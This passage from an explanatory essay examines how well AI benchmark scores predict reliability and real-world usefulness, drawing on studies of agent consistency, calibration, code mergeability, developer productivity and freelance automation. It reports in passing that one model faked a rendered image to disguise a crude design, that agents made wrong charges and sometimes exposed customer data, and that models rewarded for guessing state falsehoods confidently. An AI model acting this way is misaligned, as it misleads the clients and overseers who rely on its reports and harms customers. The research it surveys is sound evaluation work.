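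Each agent tried every task in two benchmarks five times. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second consisted of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. The team set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from rounding and server load, as with the Feynman prompt.

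| Dimension | What the team measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, actions and cost | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions have different wording | High for tool failures and format changes, uneven for wording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and is higher for successes than for failures | The match improved, but telling successes from failures improved only on τ-bench |
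| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm that could do | Recent models break fewer rules |

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their token use also varied widely, especially on GAIA, so a company would have trouble predicting its costs.

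The true consistency is probably even lower than the published scores. The metric uses the success rate over five runs, and chance variation in that rate raises the score on average. The erratic agent, whose true consistency is 0.36, would average about 0.49 with five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior varies more. Another possible reason is that a small model may fail the hard tasks every time and so score 1 for consistency on them. A better model that solves those tasks half the time would score 0, though most users would consider it an improvement.

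### The same request in different words

To test robustness to wording, the team had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. An agent's score was its accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 72% would score 0.9. The latest models generally did somewhat better than older ones, but many were still sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

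The same agents coped well when the team made their tools fail 20% of the time, or changed how dates and field names looked. The researchers find this counterintuitive, because a broken tool seems like a bigger problem than a reworded sentence. A likely explanation is that an agent usually gets an error message when a tool breaks, so it can try again, but gets no such message when it misreads a request.

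A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some may also have changed the task slightly. If so, the agent's unreliability explains less of the result. The result still matters to anyone who reads benchmark scores, because most benchmarks use a single wording for each question, while real users will use many.

### Can users tell which answers to trust?

An unreliable agent is much less of a problem if it signals which of its results are doubtful. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the agent is right. To measure it, the researchers sorted the results into groups with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its success rate $\bar{y}_b$:

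$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of results in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a software team blocks any code change that an agent is at least 85% sure contains a bug. If the agent is right about only 55% of these, the team will block a lot of good code.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. But good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. If the steady agent reports 80% confidence after every task, it is perfectly calibrated, since it succeeds 80% of the time, but you can't use its confidence to tell which two tasks it failed.

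That requires discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means the agent's confidence perfectly separates successes from failures, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models.

Suppose a firm lets an agent handle the half of the cases the agent is most confident about and sends the rest to a person. If the agent's confidence discriminates well between right and wrong answers, the person gets most of the cases the agent would get wrong. If discrimination is near chance, the person gets a roughly random half of the cases, and about half of the errors go out unchecked. Improving calibration by raising or lowering all the confidence scores together wouldn't help, because the cases would stay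 in the same order.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1). The steady agent would score 0.84 if it reported 80% confidence after every task, and 1 if it reported 100% on the eight tasks it solves and 0% on the others.

### How far to trust the overall score

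The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues admit that these choices are subjective, and they recommend looking at the separate metrics. The Brier score also depends partly on accuracy, although they present the dimensions as independent of it. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 when it is right half the time and 0.91 when it is right 90% of the time, even though in both cases its confidence is the same for the tasks it fails as for those it gets right. Some of the modest rise in the overall score may therefore come from the rise in accuracy.

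The average leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still get an excellent average. The team's separate safety score multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. This score can also look reassuring. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of ten, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. Serious ones, such as exposing a customer's data, were rare.

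The study has other limits. It used two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single scaffold for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The agents ran at a temperature of 0, which probably makes them look more consistent than they would be at the higher settings that sometimes give the best accuracy. Higher consistency also isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use.

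The central finding remains plausible despite these limits. Models released two years apart differ a great deal in accuracy, and if their consistency had improved as much, five runs on nearly 200 tasks should have been enough to detect it. The finding is less certain for agents in general, because the gains differed so much between the two benchmarks.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

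Reliability needs separate attention from capability because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability with it, since a model that is always right is always consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

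The strength of the objection depends on how close to perfect the model is. For an average accuracy $a$, pass^5 is at most $a$, when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, and at least $a^5$, when it has the same chance of solving every task.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
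| 99% | 95% | 99% |

An accuracy of 80% leaves a model's consistency almost entirely uncertain. At 99%, very little uncertainty remains, so the objection is largely right, at least for five attempts. But someone who needs a thousand correct results in a row would still learn almost nothing from the 99% figure, because the chance of a thousand successes could be anywhere from nearly zero to 99%.

These limits also apply only to the exact tasks in the test. A model could score 99% on one wording of each question and much less on another, and testing only the first wording would not reveal the difference. A highly capable model can also still make severe errors. An agent whose only error is misnaming folders is safer than one that makes slightly fewer errors but occasionally deletes folders.

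The researchers' reply is convincing for the agents they tested, but it depends on scores staying well below the maximum. Tasks that models already get right nearly every time would test the objection better.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind from Google DeepMind. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in 136 families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The model answers in text, without tools or a scaffold, so a scaffold can't be the cause of a failure.

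The researchers tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. They also met the easier standard, family pass@4, on every family of related prompts. That standard requires only one success in four attempts. The stricter standard, family pass^4, requires the model to be right across repeated attempts and all the related versions. The five averaged 85.8% on the stricter standard, and the best reached 92.4%. Among the 12 models that the researchers chose to represent the field, the weakest scored over 98% on the easier standard and 18.6% on the stricter one.

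Each family has four prompts, and a model attempts each prompt four times, which makes 16 answers. If a model got 97% of answers right and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in only about 61% of families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. This makes them more like the steady agent than the erratic one, and should make their failures easier to predict. But on average they still gave at least one wrong answer in one family in seven, and the families were built from questions that look too easy to check.

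Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the mistake happens when the model first processes the image. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture, for example, would start any further reasoning from the wrong count. The 73% is a share of all wrong answers, so it depends partly on how many of the prompts test vision and isn't an error rate for pictures.

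These results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. They began with failures people had shared on social media, then wrote new prompts of the same kinds, aiming for failures with "shock value", meaning ones that would seem absurd in such a capable model. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is not very strict, though. A prompt that all five models get right 95% of the time would produce at least one error in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, so the test may contain many questions that models almost always answer correctly, and repeated attempts are most informative for those questions.

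Perfection may also be a harsh standard. The researchers aimed for tasks that most people can do, and a person answering all 16 questions in a family might sometimes make a mistake. But people would probably miss different questions, and a user can anticipate human mistakes more easily than a model's.

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months but gives no figures. Some improvement was likely anyway, as on Humanity's Last Exam, because the researchers chose prompts that the models of May and June 2026 got wrong. Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. New questions will keep the test from saturating, but if they are always chosen for their difficulty, scores could stay flat even as models improve.

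The results partly support the objection about capability, since models with high accuracy on single attempts are also fairly reliable. But even a model with 97% accuracy can still fail at least once in one out of every seven families.

### Why models guess

A model could avoid many wrong answers by declining to answer when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues would count this as reliable behaviour. In their view, a system succeeds if it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the question to a person. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

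Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A model then scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its guess has any chance of being right. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep stating falsehoods confidently partly because developers train and select them to do well on tests that reward guessing.

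They propose taking points away for wrong answers. If the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, the expected score from answering is

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only when $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. If a model is 90% confident, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

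The penalty can reverse a ranking. For example, one model might answer all 100 questions on a test and get 70 right, while a more cautious model answers only 60 and gets 57 right.

| | Answers everything | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 57 |
| Wrong | 30 | 3 |
| No answer | 0 | 40 |
| Score without a penalty | 70 | 57 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −20 | 48 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the model that answers everything scores 13 points higher, although it makes ten times as many mistakes. A law firm that acts on the answers would probably prefer the cautious model, but a novelist looking for ideas would not, because bad suggestions are easy to ignore. No single penalty for mistakes suits everyone, so Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. A test could then ask the same questions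 at several thresholds and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

One drawback of a penalty is that a model can beat the −20 in the table by refusing every question, which scores 0. Evaluators therefore also need to report how many questions a model answered. Abstaining is useful only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is 70% confident in everything would answer every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. It would be perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers were right, but it still couldn't hold back only the wrong ones. For this reason, the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA outweighs the improvement in calibration.

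## Do high scores carry over to real work?

Even if a benchmark's answer key is correct and a model passes on every attempt, a buyer doesn't know how useful the model will be at work. Clients describe their problems badly, projects have standards that no test checks, and someone has to review the result before anyone uses it. Several teams have measured how well high scores carry over to these conditions. Most studied software, where passed tests and finished work are both fairly easy to count.

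### What does a medical exam measure?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose a model scores 95% on a medical licensing exam and its developer advertises that it can advise patients. A typical exam question supplies the relevant age, symptoms and test results in medical vocabulary, and offers several possible answers. But a patient with a bad headache may not mention a stiff neck because they don't know it matters. The patient also has to understand the reply and decide whether to go to hospital.

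Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks and lists several ways to check it. Content validity means that the tasks cover every important part of the ability. The exam lacks content validity because it never requires the model to ask a question. Predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance, and checking it here would require following real patients. For convergent validity, exam scores should rise and fall with other measures of how well models advise patients. For discriminant validity, they shouldn't track something else just as closely, such as recall of textbook facts.

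A simple calculation shows how little the exam score might matter. Suppose the model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the facts, patients mention the crucial symptom 60% of the time, and they follow good advice 80% of the time. If the model can't help without the crucial symptom, the patient does the right thing in

$$0.95 \times 0.60 \times 0.80 \approx 46\%$$

of cases. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase this to only 48%. A model that asked about the stiff neck could do much more good, but the exam doesn't reward asking.

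In a trial at Oxford, members of the public used chatbots to make medical decisions. The models did well on their own, but the people using them did not. The models evidently had much of the necessary knowledge, so the problem must have been largely in the exchange between person and model, which a harder exam of the models alone wouldn't test.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also checked how often benchmark developers deal with such problems. To find language model benchmarks, they searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a language model to help screen the 2,189 matches. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers, published between 2018 and 2024, and answered 21 questions about each.

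Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. People disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe.

Many benchmark builders also used whatever questions were easy to get. Such questions made up the whole test in 12.3% of the papers and part of it in another 27.0%. This can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on AIME and still struggle with the larger numbers that come up elsewhere.

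As mentioned earlier, only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. About half (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. That comparison matters most to someone choosing a model for work, because without it there is little basis for judging from a score how useful the model will be.

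A high score on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, is weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", as people sometimes interpret it, than of skill at grade-school mathematics. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of that skill. Its creators wrote new problems, checked them, and reported results over several runs. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and models do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination (test problems appearing in the training data).

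Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. That isn't very surprising with so many things to check, and we can't tell from it how far off any particular score is. Two reviewers who read the same paper sometimes disagreed, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. To find out how much a score overstates usefulness, researchers have to compare it with results from real work.

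### Code that passes but can't be used

Open-source software offers a good comparison because a project's maintainers already decide which changes to accept. A change, or patch, usually succeeds on a benchmark if it passes automated tests. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the project's conventions.

In a small study described in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken a human developer between 20 minutes and four hours. About 38% of the agent's attempts passed the human developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project.

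Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, so the true share of passing patches ready to merge could still have been as high as about half. All four were rejected. They all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original work. So the agent's code might have saved time even though it couldn't be merged as it was.

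The second study was larger and used real maintainers. METR (2026) recruited four of them, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and had them review 296 patches by five models. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the best a model could expect and rescaled the results:

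$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of patches the maintainers would merge}}{0.68}$$

On average, the models passed the automated tests on about 56% of the problems. The maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%. Adjusting for chance disagreement raises that to a little over 30%, about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

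The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR left out of its confidence intervals. There would still be a gap at either end of that range, about 18 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human patches, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

Much of this gap came from requirements that the tests didn't check, such as a project's coding style. Maintainers also found patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The study's design contributed too, because the models had one attempt, while a human developer whose patch needs changes gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

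It isn't clear whether newer models have narrowed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Across all five models, though, the share that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released. The study included no models from 2026.

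### Do people work faster with AI?

A patch that needs half an hour of repair could still save time, so another way to measure usefulness is to time people at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

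Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The slowdown was hard to reconcile with benchmark scores, since the best models at the time could solve roughly half of the problems on SWE-bench Verified without help.

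Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which matters because they could choose not to use it. They knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated, averaging over a million lines of code. The models made a lot of mistakes, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The models also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The trial was too small to determine how much each factor contributed to the gap.

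Earlier experiments had found that AI saved time, including one in which developers finished 56% faster. Those developers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. This task is close to a benchmark problem, and they had no existing project to fit it into. The two results are compatible if AI helps most when a task is self-contained and unfamiliar. Becker and colleagues expected this and warned against applying their result to new or small projects.

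METR (2026) tried to update the result with newer tools. The study began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, probably because they are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time. The evidence, especially developers' reluctance to work without AI, suggests that the slowdown has gone, at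 least for many developers, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

Surveys avoid this problem, but people's estimates of their own speed were wrong by about 39 points in the first trial. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about value instead of speed. The two can differ if AI changes what people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes that would have taken much longer by hand, but might never have built it without AI. Counting all that time as saved would exaggerate the benefit. Asking about value is more sensible, but the answers still depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI.

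The benefit also depends on who uses the tool. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarises a study which found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced ones, but only the experienced ones became more productive. The developers in the first METR trial were all experienced too, but they were working on code they knew extremely well, while the programmers in the larger study were presumably doing all sorts of work, which may explain the different results.

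### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work than most benchmarks are. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, about 25 hours each. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

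When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a July 2026 update in which GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder both give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of about one project.

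The gap here comes mostly from the model, because the client's requirements are written down and no inexperienced user is involved. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models but still looked unprofessional up close. In another project, which was to design a bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room.

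Newer models have clearly narrowed this gap, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% isn't all due to the models. The newer agents had better scaffolds, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. On the other hand, the automation rate doesn't count work that is slightly worse than a professional's, even though a client might be happy with it at a quarter of the price.

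The results also cast doubt on using task length to predict success. METR's time horizon rests on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, and in programming this is broadly true. But on the Remote Labor Index, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In minutes, models can produce digital art that takes a person hours, but they can't yet reliably transcribe a short piece of music. A model's time horizon for software is therefore a poor guide to the length of architecture project it can handle.

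Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Freelancers also have to work out what clients want and deal with clients changing their minds.

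### More code, but few more releases

Finishing a task also doesn't always produce something people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, which avoided comparing them with people who might be using AI without the researchers' knowledge.

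The table gives their estimates of how much each kind of output grew among developers who had adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
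| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They model each stage as a combination of what the previous stage supplies, $X$, and human effort, $H$:

$$Y = \left(aX^{\rho} + (1-a)H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

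Here $a$ sets the relative importance of code and human effort, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3 and code is a poor substitute for human effort. If $a$ is one half and $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, doubling the supply of code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because people can't process any more.

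These developers chose to adopt AI, perhaps because they were about to start a busy period, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. The researchers matched them with developers who had been equally active over the previous 12 weeks, and found no sign that the two groups had been diverging before adoption. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Lines of code are a poor measure of work because AI may just write longer code, but that can't explain why the growth also shrinks between pull requests and releases.

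Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of the four. Perhaps the extra apps were bad, or perhaps people hadn't found them yet. The data don't show which, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

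Autocomplete has increased software releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer have increased them by about 20%. But a model with a higher coding score won't remove a bottleneck in human review unless people can safely review its code less carefully. That requires code that is more trustworthy as well as more often correct.

### Do rankings carry over?

None of these studies implies that benchmark scores are useless, and METR explicitly rejects that reading of its own results. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings often carry over even when absolute scores don't. The best-known support for this is the rebuilt ImageNet test, which left the models' order unchanged. Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

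If real work is just a harder version of the test, every model's success rate falls but their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the work also requires something the test doesn't measure. Suppose model A passes the tests on 80% of coding tasks and model B on 70%, but maintainers would merge half of A's passing patches and 70% of B's. Then A produces usable work on 40% of tasks and B on 49%.

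There are hints of this problem in the METR data. On the 95 problems the maintainers covered, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was of considerably lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. A buyer who went by the test results would have had no reason to prefer Opus 4. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only 30, too few for any plausible difference in style to make it the best choice.

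The Remote Labor Index is a clearer example of a nearly correct ranking with inaccurate scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on four older agents. On two newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while the human evaluators' scores were 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The judge probably missed faults because checking a 3D model requires opening it in the right program and inspecting it, which agents also do badly.

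Scores on different tests tend to rise together, as Epoch AI's combined scale shows. If one model scores clearly higher than another on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge alike, it will probably also do better on a task that none of those tests covers.

Some scores roughly match performance on real work, as long as success is judged the same way. In METR's own collection of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on those that take a person an hour. On the 18 real tasks, which took 1.3 hours on average, it passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. Scores on METR's collection therefore predicted fairly well how often the code would work, but they couldn't predict whether it would be acceptable, because the benchmark didn't measure that.

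Models have also done large pieces of real work. If Fable 5's rate is right, it matched a professional on about 38 of the 240 freelance projects, and it was at least as likely to do so on long projects as on short ones. A much larger example is the 2026 port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the Rust programming language. Successes like these show that models can do more than pass tests. But one finished project can't show how often similar projects would fail, or how much human help they would need.

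### What a score does predict

A large difference in scores is good evidence that the higher-scoring model will do better at similar work. Rising scores are also good evidence that models are becoming more useful, as the Remote Labor Index confirms for a wide range of paid projects. A small difference is weak evidence for either conclusion, even if it is statistically significant, because qualities the test doesn't measure, such as how readable the code is, can easily outweigh it.

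The score itself is a much poorer guide to how often the work will be good enough. Even if a company found that half of one model's passing patches were acceptable, it would be risky to assume the same share for every new model. The automated judge's results, for example, were about right for the models its builders had used to adjust it, but two to three times too high for the next ones. A company that measured the acceptable share for last year's model would need to check it again for this year's, using a sample of its own work and its own standard for accepting it.

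Scores are least informative about how much an organisation will gain. That depends on how its people use the output and which step currently slows the work most. If a law firm's partners already have more draft contracts than they can check, a model that drafts twice as fast won't help much. They would gain more from a model whose drafts took half as long to check, but very few benchmarks measure checking time.

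## Can testing make up for what cannot be explained?

A firm that tries a model on its own work and records the results can learn a lot without knowing how the model works. Medicine has long relied on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and are still uncertain why it works.

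Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to prefer radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer were more likely to get cancer and to die if they took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. About half of the drugs that reach the last phase of trials fail. If medical theories are this unreliable, a hospital that chose an explainable system over a more accurate one would be accepting more errors for little benefit.

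This argument supports using a system only for tasks where someone has checked its accuracy, preferably in several settings and against the usual care. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, but nobody gives a chatbot a comparable list of approved uses. A drug is also the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, and being in a trial doesn't change how it behaves.

### When a simpler model would do

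The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand from the start. She doesn't trust explanations added afterwards, because they are wrong some of the time and users can't tell when. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model.

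An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again, using only their age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the American data Rudin discusses, so an explanation that cites race could match most of the predictions even though the model never uses race.

Rudin also denies that understandable models have to be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past convictions. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. The rules are also easier to apply correctly because they need fewer inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.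 When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data.

This evidence doesn't apply to most of what generative models do, because a contract isn't a table and nobody has a short list of rules that can draft a legal memo. But Rudin's objection to added explanations does apply, because attribution graphs describe an imperfect stand-in for a model, and a model's own explanation may leave out what decided the answer. Her advice also applies when a company uses a generative model for a job that doesn't need one. A law firm that wants to predict which clients will pay late has structured data and should try simple rules first. It could ask a generative model to write a program that applies the rules, then read and test that program.

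The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a hospital could prefer an understandable model to a black box whenever the two are about equally accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which reviews the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When no understandable model can do the work, a hospital must either rely on tests or go without a model.

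### How many successful runs are enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 runs without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time. A single failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

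To support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000, a firm would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. A lawyer who spent five minutes checking each answer would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Automatic grading is much cheaper, but graders miss failures too. If a grader catches a share $d$ of failures and finds none in $n$ runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is $3/(dn)$. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test sets no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

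Engineers in other industries often have stricter targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety levels. The table gives each level's limit for systems that act only when something goes wrong, such as emergency shutdown systems.

| Target | Failures must be rarer than | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 1 in 10 demands | about 30 demands |
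| IEC 61508, level 2 | 1 in 100 demands | about 300 demands |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 demands |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands |
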